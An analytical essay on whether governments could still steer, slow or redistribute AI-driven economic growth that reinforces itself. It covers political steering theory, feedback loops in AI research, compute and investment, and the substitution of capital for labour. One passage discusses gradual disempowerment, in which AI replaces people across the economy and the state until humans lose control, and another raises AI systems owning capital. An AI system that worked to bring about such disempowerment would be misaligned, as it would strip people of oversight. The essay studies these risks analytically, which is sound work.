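# Whether AI-driven economic growth can be steered politically once it is self-reinforcing

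## What it would mean to steer AI-driven growth

AI-driven growth is economic growth that comes mainly from AI systems doing work people used to do and from the inventions those systems help to make. It reinforces itself because part of the extra income pays for more chips, electricity and research, which produce more AI. Writers on AI disagree about whether governments could still direct, slow or redistribute such growth if it came to need very little human work.

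A single firm can illustrate the feedback loop. Suppose a firm sells an AI service that answers letters for insurance companies, running on 1,000 chips. One year's profit buys 100 more chips, which let the firm serve more insurers, so the next year's profit is larger and buys 110. If growth continues at this rate, the firm has nearly 2,600 chips after ten years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, takes it as self-evident that loops of this size already operate, since one growing firm can buy more chips without much affecting their price. The paper also describes a loop through data, in which more business produces more records that developers can use to train better models. AI capabilities could speed up in this way before the economy as a whole had changed much.

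The firm's growth is self-reinforcing, because its output pays for the inputs that produce more output, but it is steady at 10 per cent a year. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition. The growth rate would have to keep rising, for example from 10 per cent to 12 and then 15, while outside inputs such as human labour stayed fixed. If the firm has to hire an engineer and a salesperson for every hundred chips, hiring limits its pace. If AI does the engineering and the selling, that limit disappears, though others may remain. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes explosive growth depend on whether the feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. The phrase "recursive self-improvement", loosely AI that helps to make better AI, is often used without distinguishing self-reinforcing growth from self-sustaining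 acceleration. Two of the nine economists, in a note on the website of METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, trace a lot of confusion to the different definitions in use.

Self-reinforcing growth is much older than AI. It was already part of industrial capitalism, the economic order that spread from Britain starting in the late eighteenth century. Private owners held the factories and machines, hired workers for wages, sold the product and put part of the profit into more machines. Economists call productive assets such as machines and buildings "capital", people's work "labour", and the reinvestment of profit "capital accumulation". A cotton mill sold cloth, bought looms with some of the profit and used them to make more cloth, following the same circuit as the insurance firm.

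The mill, however, needed workers to run the looms and customers to buy the cloth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. In AI-driven growth the central asset is compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI, which firms buy or rent on a market. Compute yields AI labour, which is work by AI systems that would otherwise need a person. An owner who wants more labour can add chips instead of staff. How much this changes is disputed. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, presents AI as one more stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution" and compares it with markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganised relations among people on a vast scale.

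### What counts as steering

The idea of political steering comes largely from German political science. Renate Mayntz, in *Steering*, traces it to the 1960s, when West German governments hoped to plan social and economic development and scholars took over the notion of "control" from cybernetics, the study of feedback in machines and organisms. Mayntz, a sociologist, gives the concept four elements:

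- a steering subject, usually a government or another public authority;
- instruments, above all law, but also taxes, subsidies and persuasion;
- a goal;
- a target, meaning the group or process that the subject tries to influence.

To steer AI-driven growth, a national government or the European Union might try to influence the firms that build AI, run its data centres or finance that work.

Steering in this sense is an attempt that may fail. Mayntz (2004), in *Governance Theory als fortentwickelte Steuerungstheorie?*, separates the action from its effect. A government that taxes AI firms and collects almost nothing has therefore still steered, though unsuccessfully. Mayntz also assumes that the target has its own momentum, which the government tries to direct. Growth therefore does not fall outside politics merely because it reinforces itself. Anyone who claims that it does has to show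 how its momentum differs from that of other things governments try to steer.

To count as steering, an attempt to influence growth must be deliberate and made by a public authority. A war that cuts off the supply of chips slows AI without steering it, and a company that delays a product on its own initiative is not a public authority. Steering does not require good intentions. Mayntz criticises the older literature for assuming that governments act to solve collective problems, when they also act to win and keep power, and for taking working democratic institutions as given. A government that speeds up data centre construction for military advantage is therefore also steering growth. Whether its citizens have any say is a separate question, which some of the writers discussed below consider more important.

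### Four goals

People who talk about steering AI-driven growth may have any of four goals in mind.

- Stopping it, for example by a ban on building more powerful systems.
- Slowing it, so that workers, courts and regulators have longer to adjust.
- Changing its direction, for example towards tools that assist workers and away from systems that replace them.
- Changing who gains, through taxes, benefits or public ownership of the assets.

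These goals require very different things of a government. To stop growth permanently, a government needs lasting cooperation from every country that could continue on its own. A slowdown can give governments more time even if some AI development escapes it. A government that only wants to change who benefits can leave the feedback loop alone, and needs growth to continue so that there is income to share. The goals can also conflict. For example, a government that depends on taxes from AI profits has a reason to oppose a slowdown.

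In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley and conclude that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". The three write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They deny that anyone can stop the process but concede that someone can slow it, and a delay of twenty years would last for a large part of a working life.

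### Four ways to fail

Attempts to steer AI-driven growth politically can fail in four ways. An argument that politics cannot steer this growth shows, at most, the kind of failure that the mechanism it relies on would cause.

- The government cannot act. It lacks the legal power, the money, the knowledge or the time. The constitution may forbid the measure, or the firms may be in another country.
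- The government acts without effect. Barnett and colleagues give two examples. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s by classing it as a munition, and the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.
- The government succeeds only by destroying the growth. A tax heavy enough to capture most AI profits might also take the money for the next round of chips, and leave little to tax afterwards.
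- The government has the means but not the will. Ministers could act, and prefer the jobs, revenue or military strength that they expect from growth.

The list is wider than the one in the research on failed reforms. Mayntz reports that political scientists blame such failures on poor information, a wrong theory of causes, an unsuitable instrument, missing money or legal powers, weak administration, and resistance from the target. A government that lacks legal powers cannot act, and the other causes mostly make its actions ineffective. None of these causes covers a government that does not want to steer. The omission fits the bias that Mayntz herself criticises, since theorists who assume that governments are public-spirited have little reason to ask whether they want to steer.

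Whether steering fails depends on its goal. Barnett and colleagues mention that the United States nearly ended nuclear power. This was a success for opponents who wanted the industry gone, but a failure for anyone who wanted plenty of safer reactors. Similarly, a measure that halts AI-driven growth succeeds if the goal is to stop that growth, but fails if the goal is to share the proceeds.

One kind of failure can also turn into another over time. Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) describe in *Politische Steuerung* how this happened to Western governments after the 1970s. While states controlled the movement of capital across their borders, owners had to invest at home, on terms the state could influence. Governments then abolished these controls as part of a deliberate turn to freer markets, and afterwards had to keep conditions attractive for investors who could go elsewhere. Later governments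 therefore lacked a means of steering that their predecessors had chosen to give up. If AI follows the same course, when a government acts may matter as much as what it does, and its ability to steer growth today would be little evidence that it could still do so in ten years.

### The main positions

The most extreme position is that growth escapes political control. The philosopher Nick Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes capitalism as a runaway circuit of commerce and industry, with mankind as "its temporary host, not its master". On this view, the time available for decisions shrinks as the process speeds up, and by the time a government notices the problem, it is too late to act. If he is right, none of the four goals could be achieved. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute places the idea of a self-aware, all-devouring market among the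 myths of 1990s science fiction.

Barnett and colleagues argue that competition and physical constraints have already fixed the course of technology, and that a country that refuses AI will fall far behind the rest. Their argument implies two of the four failures, since a government that resists either has no lasting effect or succeeds and damages its own economy. They write very little about who gains, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still believe in redistribution. Their essay also ends with an advertisement for engineers to help bring about full automation, and a company in that business has an obvious interest in the conclusion that nobody can prevent it. Luke Drago answers in *Technocalvinism* that societies can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the argument leaves out any change in humanity's ability to act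 together, which is poor now but may improve.

Kulveit and colleagues hold that people could lose control gradually, without machines suddenly seizing power, as AI replaces them in the economy, in culture and in the state. These institutions have served human interests partly because they could not function without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. It might keep every instrument it has today but lose the will to use them on the citizens' behalf. Kulveit and colleagues think people should try to avert this danger, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that such gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms still needed large numbers of people, much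 of the process would stall too.

Mayntz and Scharpf argue that the limits on steering an economy are themselves political choices. They wrote about globalisation, well before the present AI industry existed. They accept that governments have lost much of their former control over the economy, but dispute that this is because economies are by nature closed to political direction. Applied to AI, their view allows for a good deal of pessimism, because political choices can be hard to reverse, but it makes governments responsible for the limits on steering.

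The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) are the most confident that AI can be steered. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they regard AI as being like electricity or the internet, transformative but still open to human control. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that the benefits and harms arise when people use AI. A long chain of products, habits, organisations and laws separates a new capability in the laboratory from its effects on society, and policymakers can intervene at many points along it. On this view, they could still influence the direction of growth and the distribution of its gains even if nobody could stop the research.

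In his lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He does not expect self-improvement in the laboratory to cause such a break by itself, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new drug, for example, still has to go through clinical trials, which can take ten to fifteen years however quickly a computer designs the molecule.

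## How AI-driven growth feeds itself, and how strong the effect is

Capital accumulation normally slows itself down, because machines need people to work them. Suppose a country has a fixed number of workers and 100 machines, which together produce 100 units of goods a year, and that one unit buys one machine. The country spends a fifth of its output on new machines, and a tenth of its machines wear out each year, so at first it gains 20 machines a year and loses 10. By the time it has 200 machines, each worker has twice as many to look after, and under a common textbook assumption output has risen only to about 126 units. The country now gains about 25 machines a year and loses 20. At about 283 machines, the new ones only replace those that wear out, and growth stops.

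Rich countries have kept growing because inventions made each worker more productive. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic theory, puts this improvement at about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Labour remains the scarce input because the stock of machines grows with income and the workforce does not. Inventions that make labour more productive therefore tend to earn the most, but AI could end this scarcity.

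### When capital does all the work

Suppose instead that machines do all the work, including the building of more machines. Doubling the machines then doubles output:

Y = AK

Here Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital, and A is what one unit of capital produces in a year. If owners reinvest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year (depreciation), capital and output both grow at the rate

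g = sA − δ

With A = 0.5, s = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, a capital stock of 100 units produces 50 units of output in a year. The owners reinvest 30 and lose 10 units of capital to wear, so they start the next year with 120. Those 120 units produce 60, the owners reinvest 36, 12 units wear out, and the stock reaches 144. The economy grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles in less than four years, and a shortage of workers never slows it.

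This growth reinforces itself but does not accelerate, since the rate stays at 20 per cent. For it to accelerate, A has to rise. In the simplest version of the model, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With A at 0.6 the growth rate is 26 per cent, and at 0.7 it is 32 per cent. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on raising A once labour no longer limits output. Anything that reduces the reinvested share of output, whether luxury spending or a tax, also lowers g. If the owners in the example reinvested only a fifth of output, growth would be zero. People might save less as they grew richer, but Trammell and Korinek calculate that, on the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving could not fall fast enough to stop an acceleration.

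### Substitutes and complements

How closely a real economy resembles the AK model depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1 per cent. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above one, when capital and labour are called gross substitutes, and lowers it if the elasticity is below one, when they are called gross complements.

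Lorries and drivers are complements, so a haulage firm with ten of each gains little from an eleventh lorry. If every firm buys more lorries, the firms bid up drivers' wages. A self-driving lorry is a substitute for a driver. In the extreme case, machines and people are interchangeable. Suppose people produce goods worth 60 and machines produce goods worth 40, so that labour's share is 60 per cent. With ten times as many machines, the machines produce 400 and people still produce 60, so labour's share falls to 13 per cent. Nobody's wage has fallen in this example, but the new income has gone to the machines' owners.

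At present capital and labour look more like complements, such as a lorry and its driver, than substitutes. Albrecht writes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between them are well below one, which is why returns to capital have in the past fallen fast enough as it accumulated to stop its share of income from exploding. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the figure as contested, and possibly not a stable quantity. The older estimates are a weak guide to AI because they describe machines that could not do a whole job.

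Trammell and Korinek argue that machines will eventually replace workers even if AI gets no cheaper. If somebody can build machines that do all work, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. The argument is sound, but the wait may be long. If a robot that replaces one worker costs ten times the worker's wage, and wages grow at 2 per cent a year, firms will wait more than a century before they buy it. For the change to happen within a decade or two, AI and robots would have to become much better or much cheaper.

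### The loops inside AI research

That improvement may itself come partly from AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists trace the links between algorithms, capabilities, revenue and compute. By algorithmic efficiency they mean how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so that a developer could match GPT-2, an early language model, with a seven-hundredth of the original computation. The links form several loops:

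- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The economists call this the core loop.
- Each discovery changes the difficulty of the next. It may open up new ideas, or use up one of the easy ones.
- More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute, and the compute makes AI more capable again. Revenue can also pay for data.

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.5 per cent. Then 1 per cent better algorithms speed up discovery by 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4 per cent. A small elasticity anywhere therefore weakens the whole loop, and if capability did nothing for research, the loop's strength would be zero. When separate loops return to the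 same variable, their strengths add up. If past discoveries also make new ones easier, with a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7.

Growth accelerates only if the total exceeds one. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is each year's improvement divided by the level already reached. If the total is 0.7, a 1 per cent rise in the level raises the yearly improvement by only 0.7 per cent, so the ratio falls and growth slows. At a total of one the growth rate stays constant, and above one it rises even if nobody adds researchers or chips. The same principle applies with the loops through revenue, compute and data added, and several loops can cross the threshold together even if none would alone.

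A total above one today could later fall below one. Suppose half the computing used in training goes to a procedure that AI can improve, and half to one that it cannot. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, training would still need half as much computing as before, and progress would stall after a spurt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also distinguishes the narrow skill of optimising algorithms from the broad abilities that customers pay for. AI's skill at optimising algorithms might grow in a self-sustaining way with little effect on the economy outside the laboratory.

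### How close the research loop is to the threshold

The nine economists make a rough estimate of the core loop's strength. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and chips that developers devote to research, so the economists assume that 1 per cent more research effort yields about 1 per cent better algorithms. They estimate from past AI models that a developer needs algorithms about 15 per cent better to gain one point on the index. If that extra point raises research productivity by more than 15 per cent, each gain leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates.

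They estimate that the actual gain is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model developed by Anthropic, scores 16 points more than the model the company released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become nine or ten times as productive.

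The economists consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points hides any trend, and the latest points have probably added more than the early ones. The threshold is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists another estimate of algorithmic progress, in which efficiency rises tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. The same formula then gives a threshold of about 7 per cent, which the loop would already have passed. But research effort may have grown faster than the economists assume, which would mean that the same progress took more effort and the threshold is higher. They also leave out the revenue and compute loops at this step, partly because they expect those to work more slowly. The core loop is probably still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration,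 but the margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

More recent figures show AI taking over research tasks quickly but unevenly. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that between March and October its agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, went from completing 23 per cent to 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 25 per cent of those to write the code that serves models to users.

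One of OpenAI's surveys gives a more direct indication of the loop's strength than these success rates, which are not elasticities. It asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. Taken literally, this means that 60 per cent of the team with agents is as useful as the whole team without them, a gain of about two thirds. That is hard to reconcile with a fourfold gain, although the question was hypothetical and the survey was not done at Anthropic. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents, and staff credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the technology site iXBT.

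If the loop had already become strong, AI capability should be rising faster. iXBT reports that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is modest, and it is between two measures over short periods. Epoch did find a clear acceleration on three of four metrics around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But developers were also changing their training methods and using more compute for each answer at the time, which could explain the acceleration without AI's help with research.

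### How fast machines could build more machines

Software can improve without new factories, but growth of the whole economy also needs steel, power stations and robots. The A of 0.5 in the earlier example was only an illustration. Damon Binder has tried to estimate the real figure from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, such as the ore, coal and electricity that go into steel. He added the equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out, then calculated how fast the sectors could grow together if all output went into expansion. This calculation applies g = sA − δ to many sectors at once, with s equal to one. He found that if labour were free, output would double in a little over a year.

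Binder assumes that AI and robots can already do every job and that technology does not otherwise improve. The price of the robots and computers has little effect, since a robot body costing 30,000 dollars lengthens the doubling time by only about a month. Running factories around the clock would speed up growth, while poorer ores and construction delays would slow it down. With all of these included, Binder estimates a doubling time of nine to fourteen months. Consumption has a larger effect and can raise the upper estimate to over two years.

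Today's economy could not grow like that from the first day, because it produces too many services and consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Binder therefore modelled how the mix would change if living standards stayed at least as high as they are now. On plausible assumptions about saving and construction, energy production, the slowest of the essential sectors, would take about four or five years to double. The next doubling would take about half as long.

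These figures show what full automation would make physically possible, not that any of it is about to happen. Binder concludes that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not come. That is right if the estimates are accurate, but even 398 sectors average over many products, so a shortage of one specialised item, such as the machines that print the most advanced chips, could hold everything up without appearing in the tables. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck but has not examined them in detail.

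### Whether capital reproduces itself yet

Binder's economy depends on machines made without human labour at any stage. A factory without workers is not enough if people still mine its metals or build its equipment. Economists can check this with network-adjusted factor shares, which divide a good's price between labour and capital across its whole supply chain.

Suppose a server costs 100 dollars. Its maker pays 20 in wages, keeps 30 as income from capital and spends 50 on parts. If the suppliers along the chain pay half of that 50 to workers, labour receives 45 dollars and capital 55, so the network-adjusted capital share is 55 per cent. At 100 per cent, capital would reproduce itself without any paid human work.

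Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the review of growth theory, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the figure for computers and electronics made in the United States has been very stable at around 50 per cent. In that sense, he said, nothing has yet been completely automated. When a firm spends its profits on chips and servers, much of the money still pays people somewhere along the supply chain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators updated in July 2026, likewise shows the share in electronics as flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any US sector is also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century.

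A rise in capital's share of income doesn't necessarily mean that AI is replacing workers. The share has been rising across the whole US economy, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab counts this as strong evidence of a transformation, but the rise continues an old trend. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the objection that much of the measured increase comes from housing and from markups, the margins that firms charge above their costs. If a chip maker raised its prices, for example, capital's share would rise even though no workers had been replaced.

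Automating the industries that make capital goods would be enough to speed up growth, even if capital did not replace labour elsewhere. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines multiply rapidly by themselves while labour keeps a constant share of the income from consumer goods. They regard it as a special case that depends on a particular elasticity. Still, a high labour share in restaurants and hospitals would not rule out that machines had begun to multiply this way, so the labour share in electronics is the more useful figure to watch.

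### A loop through saving and investment

AI developers buy chips before they turn a profit. Outside investors finance most of their spending, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so the pace of the compute loop depends on what investors expect. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) models how such investment could become self-sustaining.

When AI capital takes over work that people did, more income goes to the owners of capital, who save more as their wealth grows. The additional saving lowers the interest rate in the long run, which makes a larger stock of capital worthwhile, and the larger stock brings the owners still more income.

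In an ordinary economy this would soon stop, because each new machine earns less than the one before. In Caballero's model, chips running AI supply labour to go with the new machines, so returns hold steady until data, electricity or firms' ability to absorb AI runs short. The economy can therefore settle in either of two steady states, one with little AI capital and one with a great deal. Once AI capital passes a threshold between the two, the economy can carry on to the high-capital state by itself.

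An economy that starts in the low-capital state would never cross the threshold to the high-capital state if investors judged returns correctly. It crosses only if they overestimate returns for a time, bid up the price of AI firms and so finance a building boom. If they discover their mistake before the economy crosses, investment collapses and the economy slides back. If they discover it afterwards, prices fall but the data centres remain in use. Valuations are high only during the transition, because a unit of capital is worth no more in the high-capital state than in the low-capital one. In the high-capital state, workers earn higher wages but receive a smaller share of income.

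Caballero shows that a boom based on a mistake can still leave the economy permanently larger. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not indicate how near the threshold might be. The loop also ends in a steady state, so growth reinforces itself for a time but does not accelerate forever.

Income seems to be shifting towards owners, as the first step of the loop requires, though AI may have had little to do with it so far. Fortune (2026) reports that labour's share in the United States fell to 52.8 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told the magazine that the productivity gains behind the shift largely predate the AI boom. The fall itself is disputed. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel about research that finds no decline under consistent accounting rules.

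### Why research might not keep up

The main objection to predictions of accelerating growth is that new ideas become harder to find. A study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, on which Trammell and Korinek rely, implies that research effort has to grow by about 3 per cent to advance technology by 1 per cent. If AI took over all research while production still needed people, the extra output would pay for more AI research, but each round would bring a smaller gain than the last. On these figures, long-run growth would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year if the population grows by 1 per cent a year.

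A period of much faster growth could still come first, as firms moved chips into research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

Bloom's figure is an average over the whole economy, and the fields AI depends on differ greatly from it. Semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it. Software efficiency also seems to have grown somewhat faster than the number of researchers. If those rates continued and AI did all the research, progress in both fields could accelerate. Trammell and Korinek add that part of the progress in chips may have come from other industries, in which case the figure of five is too high.

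Falling research productivity is a strong argument against acceleration through research alone, but a much weaker one if AI also automates production. On a standard formula in Trammell and Korinek's review, growth accelerates when the return to research effort is larger than labour's weight in production. Bloom estimates the return at one third. Labour's weight, judged by its share of income, is more than a half, so growth does not accelerate. If automation reduced that weight to less than a third, growth would accelerate even with the same return to research.

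Research may also run into shortages before it reaches that point. AI developers test their ideas by training models, and in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Ten thousand automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting. Many improvements in algorithms have also helped mainly in very large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once the available compute becomes the limit. Trammell and Korinek think progress may need information that only real economic activity produces, such as what people learn at work, and a laboratory cannot speed that up by itself.

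OpenAI expects some of these difficulties. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September the company named compute as a possible limit on its research. OpenAI also expects researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Growth could still be very fast even if natural resources are scarce. Trammell and Korinek put resources' share of income below 5 per cent. If capital replaced all labour and resources received 5 per cent of income, technology improving by 1 per cent a year would support long-run growth of about 20 per cent a year, about twice China's rate during its three-decade boom. Scarce land and minerals would, however, keep growth from accelerating forever in this model.

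### Which loops run now

Two feedback loops already make growth in the AI industry reinforce itself. In the loop through revenue and compute, AI developers' revenue helps pay for chips, along with much larger sums from investors. That revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the core research loop, AI does part of the work that produces better AI.

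The link from AI to the wider economy is still weak. The same paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the following three. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that US output was growing at around its historical average and that the trend in productivity growth had not shifted. While AI adds so little to total output, its expansion depends on income from the rest of the economy and on investors' continued willingness to fund it.

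The stronger effects are conditional. AI research can keep accelerating on its own only if each gain in capability helps research more than such gains seem to have so far, which could happen soon. The physical economy can double every year or two only if robots and supply chains work without people, and the figures for electronics show no movement in that direction. Caballero's high-capital state requires investors to stay optimistic until enough capital is in place. AI research could therefore begin to accelerate while the rest of the economy still grows at its usual pace, and the nine economists consider this order of events more likely.

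## How markets for AI labour and compute differ from industrial capitalism

The AI industry's existing feedback loops run through markets for compute and AI labour. Governments eventually learned to tax cotton mills, inspect them and limit their working hours. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on how its markets differ from those of industrial capitalism.

| Point of comparison | Industrial capitalism | AI labour and compute | Effect on political steering |
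|---|---|---|---|
| How labour expands | Families raise workers and schools train them, over decades | Firms copy a trained model, as far as chips and electricity allow | Harder |
| Who owns the skill | The worker, who can leave | Usually the firm that developed the model | Harder |
| What accumulation does | Raises wages and lowers the return on capital | May do neither, if capital fully replaces labour | Harder, if this happens |
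| How long equipment keeps its value | Often a decade or more | Often only a few years | Mixed: investment can move away sooner, but owners keep needing new supplies |
| Who makes the equipment | Many firms in many countries | One to three firms at several stages | Easier |
| Where the equipment stands | Factories, railway lines, power stations | Very large data centres | Similar |

### Labour that firms can copy

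A mill owner who wanted twice as many weavers could recruit from farms or from abroad, but a country's workforce changes slowly because people take about twenty years to grow up and learn a trade. A workforce that grows by 1 per cent a year takes about seventy years to double.

A firm with an AI model that can handle insurance claims can start a thousand copies of it the same day, provided it has the chips. All the copies have the same skill, and when the developer improves the model, every copy can improve at once. This removes the cost of training each worker separately. Each copy still uses computing capacity and electricity while it runs, so the supply of AI labour depends on how much compute there is and how efficiently the software uses it.

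Compute is growing much faster than any human workforce. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, when developers rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant.

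The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The measure for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The number of agents at work may not have risen as much, because developers can also use the capacity for larger models or longer reasoning.

Many of the policies that governments developed for industrial economies act on people. Schooling, immigration rules and limits on working hours change how much labour employers can get, and of what kind. They do not change the supply of AI labour, which governments can influence only by acting on chips, electricity or AI firms.

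### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Under industrial capitalism, owners as a group could gain only so much by accumulating capital. Trammell and Patel argue in their December 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, that this limit held for centuries and will disappear once capital can fully replace labour. They are answering the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in a 2013 book that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it.

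Adding machines has raised the combined income of capital owners only up to a point, because machines have needed people to run them. Suppose a country has 100 machines that earn their owners 10 dollars each, or 1,000 dollars in all. One owner adds ten machines, but there are no extra workers to run them, so the return on every machine falls to 8.50 dollars. That owner may still earn more than before, but owners as a group now earn only 935 dollars, and wages have risen by more than output has. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who sell water in a desert. If they dig so many wells that the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so low that they earn less than before.

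There is strong evidence that capital has historically not been highly substitutable for labour. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this, and the result is very robust at least for the United States. Among the most technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to pay a smaller share of income to the owners of capital. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which would make little sense if machines could easily replace workers.

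Piketty's main evidence against capital and labour being complements comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both had less capital relative to output than before or since. If the two were complements, capital owners' share of income should have risen, but it fell slightly. Trammell and Patel think the fall has other explanations, including the unusually heavy regulation of capital at the time. If they are right about regulation, the episode suggests that governments could hold down owners' income.

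Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots eventually to work without people. They define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and every product has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a fairly close substitute. In that state, the return on machines need not fall as their number grows, and owners who save more or invest better become increasingly richer than other owners. If one fortune grows by 10 per cent a year and another of the same size by 8 per cent, the first is two and a half times as large after fifty years. Under industrial capitalism, falling returns and rising wages would have worked against such a gap.

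Ownership would also be very unequal from the start. The wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their underused workers more productive.

In an industrial economy, a growing stock of machines raised wages even if parliament did nothing. In the economy that Trammell and Patel describe, the gains are shared only if governments decide to share them, and governments have to keep renewing that decision because inequality starts to grow again whenever they stop. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries.

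In *Dos Capital*, Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from their premises, but objects that several premises are unstated. One is that people, not AI systems, still own the capital. Another is that courts keep enforcing property claims of any size, even when the owners contribute nothing that machines could not supply. If either premise fails, inequality among people may be a minor problem, and a tax on human owners would miss most of the wealth.

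### Whether people will still pay for human work

Ben Thompson doubts that the demand for labour would vanish. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, he points out that 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1 per cent do now. Machines took over the farm work, food became cheap, and people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson expects this to happen again, because people will value work for being done by a person. He thinks they will prefer human partners, human art and human podcasters even when machines are technically better.

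The farming precedent is weaker than it looks, because displaced farm workers moved to factory and office jobs that machines could not yet do, and full automation would leave no such jobs. Thompson's second argument does not have this weakness, since no machine can make it true that a person did the work.

The economist Alex Imas described to Patel an experiment on this preference, in which participants offered real money for an art print. When they believed only one copy existed, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When they were told there were 500 copies, their offers for the human-made print fell a lot, while their offers for the AI print did not change. Part of the premium therefore seems to depend on rarity or on a feeling of connection with the artist, which would limit how much employment it can support. Imas thinks the premium could still matter in ordinary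 jobs. For example, patients might pay extra for a doctor who explains the diagnosis in person, even if AI did everything else.

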